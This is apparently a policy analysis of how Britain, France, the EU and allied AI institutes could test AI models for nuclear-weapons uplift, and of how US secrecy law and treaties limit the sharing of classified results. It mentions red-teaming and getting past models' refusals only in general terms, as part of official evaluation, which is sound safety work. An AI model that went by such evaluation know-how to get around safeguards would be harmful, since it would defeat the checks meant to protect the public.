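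The nuclear trial's finding of "no uplift" is good evidence against a very large effect, but the trial could have missed a moderate one. It compared 46 plans written with the model to 89 written without it, and corrected for multiple comparisons. If, for illustration, ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20 points and the correction covered 20 comparisons, the standard error would be 20 × √(1/46 + 1/89), or about 3.6 points, and a difference would have to reach about 11 points to count as significant. A model that improved plans by 10 points would pass that test only about four times in ten, and it would have to pass the test for revised plans as well.

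Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are predictions. An expert can see when a plan omits an essential step, but can less reliably estimate whether a smuggler would get past a particular border post.

### What an unclassified test can establish

An unclassified test can show whether a model refuses harmful requests, how well it knows the published literature, and whether it helps non-experts write better plans for theft, smuggling or a radiological attack. Other researchers can repeat the test and argue about the method, which they can't do with the NNSA's tests. A very low score is also useful, but only if the model was answering as well as it could. Li and colleagues argue that a model that does badly on questions closely related to the dangerous ones probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too, while a model that does well may still be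 unable to combine what it knows. The report on *Gemini 2.5* makes the same assumption about its multiple-choice questions and calls the knowledge they test "necessary, but not sufficient" for severe harm.

Unclassified tests cannot establish whether a model's advice on weapon design is correct where public information is missing or wrong. Their answer keys come from public sources, so any mistake those sources share also distorts the scores. The tester will mark a model correct for repeating the mistake and wrong for working out the true answer, even though the true answer is more dangerous.

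## Britain and France: allies with nuclear weapons of their own

The British and French governments, unlike independent researchers, do not have to rely on public sources for the correct answers when they test an AI model. Both employ scientists who design nuclear weapons and could judge whether a model's advice would work. Britain also receives American weapons information under a 1958 treaty, which gives its scientists more knowledge to test a model with, but they need American consent to pass that information on. Neither government appears to have published a test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge.

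### How weapons information can leave the United States

The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* permits the exchange of Restricted Data with other nations only under section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act. Section 144, found in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, allows several kinds of cooperation. Congress wrote these provisions long before anyone tested chatbots, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

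| Part of section 144 | What Washington may share | Main condition | Could it support an AI test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Data on civilian reactors, production of nuclear material, health and safety | Nothing on the design or fabrication of weapons | Perhaps, for questions about making nuclear material |
| (b) | Data, including design information, needed for defence plans, training, judging enemies' capabilities or compatible delivery systems | The ally contributes substantially to mutual defence | Possibly, as a way to judge what an enemy could do |
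| (c)(1) | Data on atomic weapons | The ally has made substantial progress and needs the data to improve its weapons | Hardly, since a test improves nobody's weapons |
| (c)(2) | Data on military reactors | The ally contributes substantially to mutual defence | No |
| (d) | Data needed to account for material and weapons, verify a treaty or agree on classification standards | The President finds that sharing serves both countries' security | Not as written |

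Congress added part (c) on July 2, 1958, and Britain and the United States signed their treaty the next day. To receive weapons data under (c)(1), an ally must have made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The congressional committee on atomic energy said at the time that it expected an ally to have its own laboratories and factories and to be able to make a variety of weapons. Theoretical knowledge and a few test explosions would not be enough. In 1958 Britain was the only ally that could meet this standard.

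The condition keeps the United States from helping a new country get the bomb. It also means that the allies entitled to the fullest American design information are those that could already write much of an AI test without it. Congress set no such condition for military reactors, so Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, can receive Restricted Data on submarine propulsion under AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation*.

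Cooperation under section 144 also requires a formal agreement under section 123 of the Act. The White House's *Amendment to the Agreement between the United States of America* (2024) lists what President Biden sent Congress to change the British treaty: the text of the change, his written approval, a joint memorandum from the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, and a classified addendum. He had determined that the cooperation would promote the common defence and security without posing an unreasonable risk to it. Congress then had a set period to block the change. The two governments signed in July 2024, and the amended *Agreement between the United States of America and the United Kingdom* entered into force on November 14. Nearly four months is too long to wait for permission to test one model, so in practice an AI test would have to fit an existing agreement.

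### The Mutual Defence Agreement

The British treaty, the Mutual Defence Agreement, is the most comprehensive of its kind that the United States has with any country, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The two countries exchange nuclear materials, equipment and information. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* states that the treaty does not provide for the transfer of weapons or of control over them.

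The work mostly involves the US weapons laboratories and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and makes British warheads and has its main site at Aldermaston, west of London. One recent subject is the W93, a possible new American warhead. In 2023, the NNSA's head described the American work as separate from but parallel to Britain's replacement warhead, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *the mutual defense agreement*.

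The two governments rewrote the two rules on sharing information in Article II of the treaty in the *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (UK government, 2024). Under the first, they share what they jointly consider necessary for defence plans, training, evaluating potential enemies' capabilities, delivery systems and military reactors. Under the second, which covers information that would improve the recipient's own weapons, the government that holds the information consults the other but decides alone whether to send it. The United States can therefore refuse a British request for design information without breaking the treaty, and Britain's only remedy is further consultation.

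The main change to the Mutual Defense Agreement in 2024 was the removal of the expiry date on transfers of nuclear material and equipment (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement*, 2024). The exchange of information, which an AI test would need, already had no expiry date.

But the old expiry date did make officials explain the treaty to Parliament every ten years. In October 2024 a House of Lords committee questioned Joe Pitt-Rashid of the Ministry of Defence, who described many of the changes as "housekeeping". He withdrew the word after peers objected that they were losing a regular opportunity for scrutiny, according to the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024). Peers now have no fixed occasion to ask whether the two countries use the treaty to test AI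 models.

### Could the treaty cover an AI test?

A less noticed change in 2024 matters more for AI. The governments added a sentence stating, "for the avoidance of doubt", that the five purposes include support for "nuclear threat reduction capabilities". The U.S. Department of Energy describes this mission as keeping nuclear material away from non-state groups and cooperating to counter terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction.

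Article II of the treaty would seem to let the NNSA give AWE the answer key for a test of whether a chatbot could help terrorists build a crude weapon, if both governments considered the exchange necessary. The key would contain Restricted Data, which the treaty covers under the name Atomic Information, and the purpose would be to counter nuclear terrorism. A test of whether a chatbot could help a hostile state fits a little less well. It could count as evaluating an enemy's capabilities, but the treaty refers to capabilities in the "employment" of atomic weapons, which more naturally means using them than building them. The rule on improving the recipient's weapons fits worst, because knowing whether Claude can describe a warhead would not help AWE improve British ones.

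There are two legal difficulties. First, Section 144 doesn't mention threat reduction, so American lawyers would have to justify it under one of the purposes that Congress listed. Biden told Congress that the amendment met all statutory requirements, which suggests that his lawyers had done so. Second, Article V of the treaty lets the recipient use the information only for defence plans in both countries' interest, unless the governments agree otherwise for civil uses. A test for the Ministry of Defence would meet that condition more easily than one meant to help a company decide whether to release a chatbot.

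Neither government appears to have said publicly that it has used the treaty to test AI. The amendment, Biden's letter, the Energy Department's fact sheet and the British memorandum do not mention such testing. This is only weak evidence that no such exchange has happened, because much of what passes under the treaty is secret and the addendum is classified.

### What UK AISI has published

Almost everything the British government publishes about dangerous AI capabilities comes from UK AISI. The institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes them as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. The institute has £360 million in government funding, while CAISI, its American counterpart, was to receive about $10 million for the year.

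The AI Security Institute's fullest account of its results is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems over two years. The report lists six subjects, none of them nuclear weapons: hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, and effects on society.

The institute's biology results show how much an official tester can publish about a dangerous subject while keeping the details of its high-risk tasks secret. In one study, the odds that non-experts would write a feasible plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with an advanced model as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also had some AI-written laboratory plans tested in practice.

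UK AISI's more recent work follows the same pattern. Its blog posts of May and June 2026 cover hacking, oversight of AI systems and whether models admit to being AI. On November 29 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI's growing risks. Press coverage of the letter, including The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, focuses on self-improving AI and weak methods of controlling it, and reports no nuclear finding.

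The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its September release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons.

The AI Security Institute may still have run nuclear tests without publishing them. In *Our Research Agenda*, the institute writes that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because the work is sensitive. The agenda lists "dual-use science" (science with both beneficial and harmful uses) as a priority but deliberately leaves out all details. The published part of this work covers chemistry and biology, and outsiders cannot know whether the unpublished part includes nuclear physics.

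There are some reasons to doubt that UK AISI has a large nuclear programme. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described the institute's focus as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The agenda names several government partners, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, but not AWE. But it also mentions "the national security community", a phrase broad enough to include AWE. AWE could also run nuclear tests of AI models itself, in which case the institute might have nothing to publish.

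### AWE and UK AISI have different American partners

A good British test would need both organisations. AWE knows which answers are right. UK AISI knows how to bring out a model's full abilities and get past its refusals, and it has the agreements with developers. But the Defence Secretary is responsible for nuclear weapons and for the 1958 treaty, while UK AISI is a directorate of the science department. Graders would also be scarce. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that relatively few people are qualified to take part in the most advanced nuclear programmes, and AWE needs those people to work on its warheads.

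The two organisations also work with different parts of the American government. AWE works with the NNSA's laboratories under the treaty, whereas UK AISI's partner is CAISI. On April 1, 2024, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding between their AI institutes. The institutes were to develop common testing methods, share information about models' capabilities and risks, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model. They later jointly tested the biological, hacking and software-development abilities of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

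UK AISI's 2024 partnership with the US AI Safety Institute gave it no obvious way to get nuclear test results. Biden's October 2024 memorandum left nuclear testing to the Energy Department, so the US institute had no nuclear findings of its own to share.

An NNSA result could still reach UK AISI indirectly. Under the treaty, NNSA could send it to AWE or the Ministry of Defence, which could show it to UK AISI staff with British clearances and a need to know. The treaty leaves such sharing within Britain to security policies agreed by the two governments, but it is much stricter about sharing with other countries.

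### A question from Canada

Under originator control, a government that receives classified information may not pass it on without the consent of the government that supplied it. Article VII of the treaty extends this rule to everything supplied under the treaty, whether classified or not.

In a hypothetical example, the NNSA tests a new American model and tells the Ministry of Defence, under the treaty, that the model gives useful help with one stage of making a weapon. Canada, a close ally of both countries, is considering restrictions on the model. A Canadian official asks the British government whether it knows of any nuclear concern.

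The British official knows the answer but isn't allowed to give it to Canada without a US decision. Article VII offers two ways forward. Washington can confirm that it has met every requirement of US law for telling Canada directly, and then authorise Britain to pass the result on. Or it can inform Britain that it has already told Canada. If the result contains weapon-design data, Washington can't use part (c)(1) of section 144, because Canada has never developed nuclear weapons. It would have to use another part of the section or remove the secret details.

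If Washington refuses, or takes longer to reply than Canada can wait, the British official can say only that Britain does not comment on such matters. Britain has to give this response every time, because otherwise declining to comment would reveal the answer.

Britain might prefer to answer from its own tests. If AWE had tested the model with British questions and British reference answers, Britain would own the result and could share it under its own arrangements with Canada. AWE would need to record its verdict before seeing the American one. Otherwise the United States could reasonably object that Britain was using its verdict to pass on the American one.

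After almost seventy years of exchange, AWE may find it hard to tell which of its reference answers are British. The treaty solves this problem for nuclear material. If American material loses its identity by mixing with British material, Britain may pass some of the mixture to another country as long as it keeps an equivalent amount. That rule doesn't work for knowledge, so a cautious lawyer would probably treat any reference answer derived even partly from American information as American.

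Publishing a result would be harder than telling Canada. Both governments must review anything either wants to publish that uses or derives from information exchanged under the treaty. These obligations would continue even if the treaty ended. They also limit an offer Burnham made in late November, when he said he was opening up UK AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute can lend its staff and teach its methods, but it can't share American nuclear results without permission.

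### France

France has fewer American secrets to protect than Britain. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, two years after the United States agreed to help Britain. The military applications division of the French atomic energy commission (CEA) designs the country's warheads and simulates them on its own supercomputers.

France would now easily meet the condition of substantial progress, so its narrower relationship with Washington is largely a political choice. When a peer asked about France in 2024, Pitt-Rashid, a British official, said he believed there was some high-level collaboration and dialogue, but nothing as deep as Britain's relationship with the United States. His answer was cautious, and he may not have known the details.

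The United States and France have worked together more closely than their formal agreements suggest. Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist, revealed in 1989 that American officials had helped the French weapons programme in the 1970s through "negative guidance". French scientists described what they planned to do, and the Americans indicated when they were on the wrong track, so they could help without handing over designs. An AI test could easily have the same effect. If a French team sent a model's answers to the NNSA and the agency marked the wrong ones, it would be giving negative guidance again.

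Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, French secrecy law has no clear equivalent of "born secret". Under the penal code, information generally becomes a national defence secret when an authority classifies it, at one of two levels, Secret or Très Secret. If a French company's model wrote a convincing weapon design, the document would therefore not automatically be classified, although the company might break other laws by sharing it. French law also permanently closes public archives that could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Officials can also mark a document "Spécial France", which keeps it from all foreigners, including allies. If they marked a test result this way, Canada would have no better chance of getting results from France than from Britain.

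France set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including the state cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. The CEA was not a founding member, and INESIA does not appear to have published any nuclear results.

France may still find it easier than Britain to combine expertise in AI and nuclear weapons. The Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security helps run INESIA and oversees the protection of defence secrets across the government. The CEA employs both civilian AI researchers and weapons scientists, but it is not publicly known whether anyone has asked them to test a model together.

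### What an independent verdict would need

Access to the model is the hardest requirement for both countries to meet. Developers give UK AISI early access under voluntary agreements, and the June 2026 export order showed how quickly the US government can interrupt it. Even uninterrupted internet access would not be enough for classified questions, for which AWE would need a copy of the model on a classified British computer.

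Neither country needs permission to test open-weight models. UK AISI found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If nuclear knowledge follows a similar pattern, AWE or the CEA could test an open-weight model today and learn roughly what the best closed models could do half a year ago. That is a big assumption, because a model's nuclear knowledge may depend more on what its developer included in the training data than on its general ability. France could also ask Mistral, a French company, for access to its unreleased models without involving Washington.

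The reference answers are a problem mainly for Britain. AWE probably knows more than the CEA about what American graders would look for, but this knowledge makes its verdict less independent. If a mistaken belief has passed between the American laboratories and Aldermaston, graders on both sides would mark the same wrong answer as correct. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that distinct scientific communities on each side of the Atlantic bring "fresh perspectives" to shared problems. The same argument supports getting a second verdict on AI models, and French scientists, who have shared less with the Americans, may offer a fresher perspective than British ones.

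Britain would also have more to lose than France by publishing a verdict that the US government disliked. If AWE concluded that an American model was dangerous after the NNSA had cleared it, Britain would be contradicting the agency whose laboratories help it maintain its warheads. It would also be criticising a product of the industry whose models UK AISI needs to test. These risks could restrain British officials more than any clause in the treaty. France depends less on American help and could speak more freely, although its own habits of secrecy make a public verdict unlikely.

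Britain and France could also test AI together. Under a 2010 treaty they share a facility at Valduc, in eastern France, where each can run experiments on its own warheads without showing the other the results. In a similar arrangement for AI, each would run the same open-weight model on its own classified computers, grade the answers against its own key, and share only its verdict. If the verdicts differed, both governments would know that at least one team had missed something. Britain would still have to make sure that its verdict revealed no American information.

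## Allies without nuclear weapons: the European Union and the network of AI institutes

Unlike Britain and France, most American allies don't employ people who could judge a model's nuclear answers from their own knowledge. This problem is hardest for the European Union (EU). Its law requires AI companies to assess the nuclear risk of their most capable models and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, but the AI Office lacks the weapons knowledge to judge the reports. France is an EU member, but its nuclear secrets belong to the French state, and the Commission has no right to see them.

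### What EU law requires

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to use up-to-date methods to test general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", and to assess and reduce any such risks. In practice, the models covered are the most capable on the market. The article doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that need attention.

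The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and companies sign voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed it. Meta refused, so it must show its compliance with the Act in another way. Signatories must always assess four risks, however unlikely they think those risks are. One is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier to design, acquire or use such weapons or materials.

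The company has to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a real attacker could. The Code suggests methods including red-teaming, uplift trials and "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which are unclassified tests. The Commission therefore accepts that a company may have to examine nuclear risk with substitutes for the secret material. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A company that searches early for a qualified evaluator and finds none may go ahead without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

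The Code is stricter about thresholds. For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. This requirement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. But the Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single risk, so a company can write tiers that describe only biological and chemical threats, as OpenAI did in 2026, and still claim to have tiers for the whole group. Under its preamble, the Code is to be interpreted according to its purpose, and on that reading, tiers that no nuclear ability could trigger are inadequate. The AI Office could raise this objection without expertise in nuclear weapons.

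Companies send the AI Office a Model Report describing their tests and why they consider the risks acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office can accept most of it up to 15 business days later. The Office doesn't license models, so it may not learn of a gap in the nuclear tests until Europeans are already using the model.

### When the nuclear result is classified

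Suppose an American company that has signed the Code releases a new model in Europe. Its Model Report covers nuclear risk in one paragraph, which states that the NNSA tested the model, the results are classified, and the company considers the risk acceptable.

The European Commission's Code lets a signatory redact parts of its report if a national security law that binds it requires this, and the Atomic Energy Act is plainly such a law. The company may have very little to redact, though. The Code requires all the relevant test results, an account of the scoring and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, but if the NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, as it does with Anthropic, the company never had the rest. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can request any further information it needs to assess whether a company complies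 with the Act, but it can't make a company hand over documents that only a foreign government holds.

The company does have the verdict, and a bare verdict such as "no serious concern" probably isn't classified. If the company is withholding it because of company policy or a promise to the NNSA, national security law may not require the redaction, and the exemption may not apply. The AI Office should therefore ask for the verdict explicitly and, if the company refuses, ask which law prevents disclosure. It can also promise to protect the answer. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, everyone who applies the Act should protect national security interests and the integrity of classified information.

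The conditions of the test would be almost as useful to the AI Office as the verdict. The company should know which version of the model it supplied and when, whether that version still refused dangerous requests, and whether the NNSA finished before the release. The Code already requires the company to describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, or to arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly, so a short letter from the NNSA would do. The AI Office would learn a great deal from a letter stating that the agency tested an older version for three days with all its refusals in place, and the letter would reveal no nuclear information.

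| Item | Can the AI Office demand it from the company? | Can the AI Office check it? |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA's verdict | Yes, unless US law forbids the company to share it | No, though the NNSA could confirm it |
| Version tested, date and conditions | Yes, as far as the company knows them | Partly, against the company's records |
| NNSA's questions, answers and scores | Only what the company holds and may lawfully share, probably nothing | No |
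| Company's unclassified nuclear tests | Yes, with samples | Yes, by repeating them |
| Radiological tests | Mostly, since little of this is secret | Yes, with radiation specialists |
| The model | Yes | Yes, within the limits of the tester's knowledge |

The AI Office should ask about radiological risk separately. A company that writes "nuclear and radiological: classified" is probably applying the exemption too broadly, because most information on radiological devices falls outside the Atomic Energy Act. If the company has no radiological results of its own, the AI Office can ask why.

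It is less clear whether the NNSA's work satisfies the Code's requirement for an outside evaluation. The agency clearly has the expertise, and it doesn't depend on the company for money or take orders from it. But outside evaluations must also meet the Code's scientific standards, which include reproducibility. A tester can demonstrate reproducibility through peer review, by having someone else repeat the work, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data and methods. The NNSA could have its laboratories repeat each other's tests, but the AI Office would again have to take the agency's word for it. On a strict reading, the company still needs an outside evaluator for the unclassified part of the risk. That reading seems better, because otherwise one classified paragraph could replace all the evidence Europeans can examine.

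The Commission could also ask Washington directly. The Commission has its own rules, rooms and cleared staff for classified documents, and a 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States protects each other's classified information. The agreement could cover a confidential verdict from which the NNSA had removed all Restricted Data. It wouldn't give the Commission access to the answer key, because the part of US law that permits sharing nuclear information for defence purposes covers other nations and regional defence organisations to which the United States belongs, and the EU is neither.

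### The Commission's power to test models itself

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including by running its own tests. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model if the company's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. An empty nuclear section would seem to count as insufficient information. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

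*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, allows the European Commission to demand access to a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and anything else the company's own employees can use. The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the testers' activity. Both powers would matter in a classified test. With the weights, testers could run the model on a secure government computer, so the company would not see their questions.

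The Commission therefore has a stronger legal claim to the model than UK AISI, which relies on voluntary agreements. But it has never had to enforce that claim against a company bound by an order like the US export order of June 2026. Such a company would have to either break American law or risk a European fine, and it would almost certainly risk the fine.

Deciding what to ask the model is harder, and the AI Office has hired help for this. Its €9.08 million tender has six parts, the first of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*. An equal split would give each part about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over the three-year contract. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, leads the consortium that won the first part, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).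 The consortium will write attack scenarios, set thresholds, develop tests, red-team models and brief the Commission on new developments.

The consortium's expertise leans towards biology. SecureBio (2026), one of its three main members, describes its own work under the contract as entirely biological, including a virology test it had already developed. Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor, has more relevant experience because it worked on Amazon's trial in which non-experts planned to smuggle nuclear material. Neither FAR.AI's announcement nor SecureBio's mentions security clearances or classified information. The consortium can probably do good work on radiological devices, theft and smuggling, where much of the evidence is public, but it can't tell the AI Office whether a model's advice on weapon design is right.

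These firms' work for AI companies could also cause difficulties. When the Commission appoints an independent expert to test a model, it must consider whether the expert has had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI's September 2026 system card, and Nemesys Insights worked with Amazon. The Commission's regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts with such ties. Excluding them would make tests hard to staff, because the people who know how to test models mostly learned by working for the companies that make them.

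The Commission has nuclear specialists, though not in the AI Office. Its Joint Research Centre studies nuclear forensics and safeguards, the measures that detect whether a country is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Commission also has inspectors who check enrichment and reprocessing plants across the EU. These specialists could write and grade demanding questions about the production and theft of nuclear material, and they would know a good deal that isn't in textbooks. Borrowing them would be the cheapest improvement the AI Office could make.

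### What the member states could add

National security remains the responsibility of each EU country, and under the EU treaties no government has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Governments can still volunteer information, and they have a natural opportunity when the AI Office consults a board of national representatives, which it must do before testing a model.

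Among EU members, France could offer the most help. The Commission could obtain the weights, French weapons scientists could run the model on one of their own classified computers, and France could tell the Commission only the verdict. This would involve no American secrets, so the United States would have no right to object, at least under its secrecy laws. Germany and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons but are partners in Urenco, a company that enriches uranium, so they have classified knowledge about one of the hardest steps towards a bomb.

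A French official would have reason to hesitate, however. If the Commission used a French verdict to justify a fine, the company could ask to see the evidence in order to defend itself. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the case file without redactions, although they may not pass the documents on to the company. The Commission's regulation excludes confidential information and internal documents of national authorities from this right, but it also lets the Commission disclose whatever is "necessary to prove an infringement". In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers, if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence. But the Commission, not France, would make that judgment, and the regulation, which was plainly written to protect business secrets, doesn't mention classified information.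 France would probably want a firm agreement on disclosure before it shared anything.

The Commission could more easily use a secret verdict as a warning than as grounds for a formal decision. It could then test the model further with public information and base any such decision on those results.

Restricting the model is the most drastic option. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission's notice of its tender for outside help, explains that the Commission can request that a company reduce a risk or limit a model's availability. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. A company that has followed the Code and redacted only what American law requires may well not have broken the Act. The Commission could more easily insist on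 a wider safety margin, which the Code already requires companies to adjust for the limits of their tests. In the nuclear case, that could mean a classifier for nuclear conversations, or stricter checks on users before giving them access to a version with fewer safeguards.

### The network of AI institutes

Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have no equivalent of the Commission's new powers. They cooperate on testing through a network they founded with the EU, France, Kenya, Singapore, Britain and the United States in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten members first called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

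The network's first three joint exercises had little to do with weapons. In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, multilingual ability and a tendency to make up facts about a text it had been given. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

In early 2025, Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, which tested the open-weight models Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. AI models graded the responses, and people checked the grades. Overall, the safeguards worked slightly less well in other languages than in English.

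The third exercise, in July 2025, concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered hacking. The institutes used public benchmarks, more to learn how to run such tests consistently than to measure how dangerous the models were.

None of the three tested nuclear knowledge, and the network doesn't appear to have published a test that does. The network would be poorly suited to a test that used classified information, because its members include countries with very different relationships to Washington, and their institutes mostly belong to science, technology or standards bodies. Japan's is part of a government agency for information technology, and South Korea's is in a state electronics laboratory.

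The exercises could still improve nuclear testing. If small differences in settings change the score on a public test, they can also make two classified verdicts differ. A shared method would let governments rule out this cause before accusing each other of poor judgment. The network could also check whether a model refuses nuclear requests in Korean or Farsi as reliably as in English, since someone trying to build a weapon need not write in English. Graders would not need an answer key for this, because they only have to see whether the model tried to help.

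*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a more ambitious proposal. Companies would tell AI institutes about early signs of a dangerous capability before a model's release, instead of waiting until the model reached an agreed limit. The institutes would protect the information more tightly as the model approached the limit, classifying it if necessary, and would share it with each other through existing arrangements for exchanging classified information. Early signs are less secret. If a company noticed that a model had begun to solve hard public problems in nuclear engineering, for example, it could share that result with every institute in the network. But the proposal becomes much more difficult as the model improves, because the existing arrangements for nuclear secrets are for defence and do not include AI institutes.

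### NATO's ATOMAL agreement

The broadest of these arrangements is a NATO agreement of 1964, in force since 1965, on cooperation over atomic information. People usually call it ATOMAL, after the marking NATO puts on documents that contain American or British atomic information. Under it, the United States shares Restricted Data with countries that have no nuclear weapons of their own, including Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. For example, the information helps allied air crews train to carry the American bombs kept in Europe.

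The ATOMAL agreement limits sharing to four purposes, which follow the Atomic Energy Act: making defence plans, training people to use atomic weapons and defend against them, judging how potential enemies could use such weapons, and developing delivery systems that fit the weapons. These purposes mostly require knowing what a weapon does and how to handle it. Much of what ATOMAL provides would therefore be of little help in grading a chatbot's advice, even if lawyers approved that use, because graders need to know how to make a weapon and which published accounts are wrong.

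The lawyers would have trouble approving it anyway, because the 1964 agreement, like the British treaty, refers to how an enemy could use atomic weapons but not to how it could build them. It also lacks the sentence on reducing nuclear threats that Britain and the United States added to their treaty in 2024, and amending the agreement would require the consent of many more governments.

ATOMAL also excludes countries outside NATO, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and four EU members (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta). Because originator control applies, a German defence official who learned something about a model through ATOMAL couldn't pass the information on to the AI Office in Brussels, which is the body with the power to act on it.

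Some allies without nuclear weapons have relevant secrets of their own, as Urenco's partners do. An Australian company, Silex Systems, developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers, and in 2001 the US Energy Department classified the technology as Restricted Data. Australia and the United States already had an agreement for sharing information on it. Australian specialists could grade a model's answers on laser enrichment very well, but they would need to check with the US government before telling anyone else the result.

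### The arguments over wider sharing

The main reason to share more with allies is that an error by the NNSA could otherwise go unnoticed. Allies also have to decide whether to allow, restrict or ignore American models, and a regulator who knows nothing about a model's nuclear abilities can easily be too lenient or too strict. The EU in particular can force a company to act, which the NNSA can't, so EU regulators might be able to do more with useful information than officials in Washington do.

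One argument against sharing answer keys with allies is that nuclear secrets have leaked from an allied country before. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, copied centrifuge designs and took the knowledge home, where it became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. The Netherlands was a close ally with no interest in helping Pakistan. Each additional country with an answer key would add people who could copy it, and an answer key is short enough to copy easily. It would also still be useful to a weapons programme decades after the AI model it was written for had gone out of use.

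An ally might also use the information for a weapons program of its own. South Korea pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s until the United States pressed it to stop, and in recent polls most South Koreans have supported having them. A list of errors in the public literature would save South Korean scientists time, whatever Washington's reason for sending it.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons also raises a legal objection. In force since 1970, it bars the United States from assisting a country without nuclear weapons "in any way" to make them. American lawyers could reply that the purpose of an AI test is to stop people from making weapons. The United States has also shared information under ATOMAL for as long as the treaty has existed, so it evidently doesn't regard all nuclear information as forbidden assistance. But sharing information about effects on defence plans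 is much easier to justify than sharing corrections to a weapon design, and other governments would be suspicious. American diplomats would have trouble objecting if China or Russia shared similar answer keys with its own friends.

Sharing the answer key with an ally would also improve checking less than having the ally write its own. In an invented example, errors in the key make the NNSA miss 5% of dangerous models, and its graders miss 5% of the rest, for a total of about 9.8%. If an ally independently grades the same answers with the same key, the share missed by both teams is still about 5.2%, because the ally repeats every error in the key. If the ally uses an independent key of equal quality, that share falls to about 1% (9.8% of 9.8%). Allies without weapons scientists can't write such a key, so giving them the American one would spread the most sensitive information for the smaller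 improvement. The AI Office would gain more from a key written by France than from a copy of the NNSA's.

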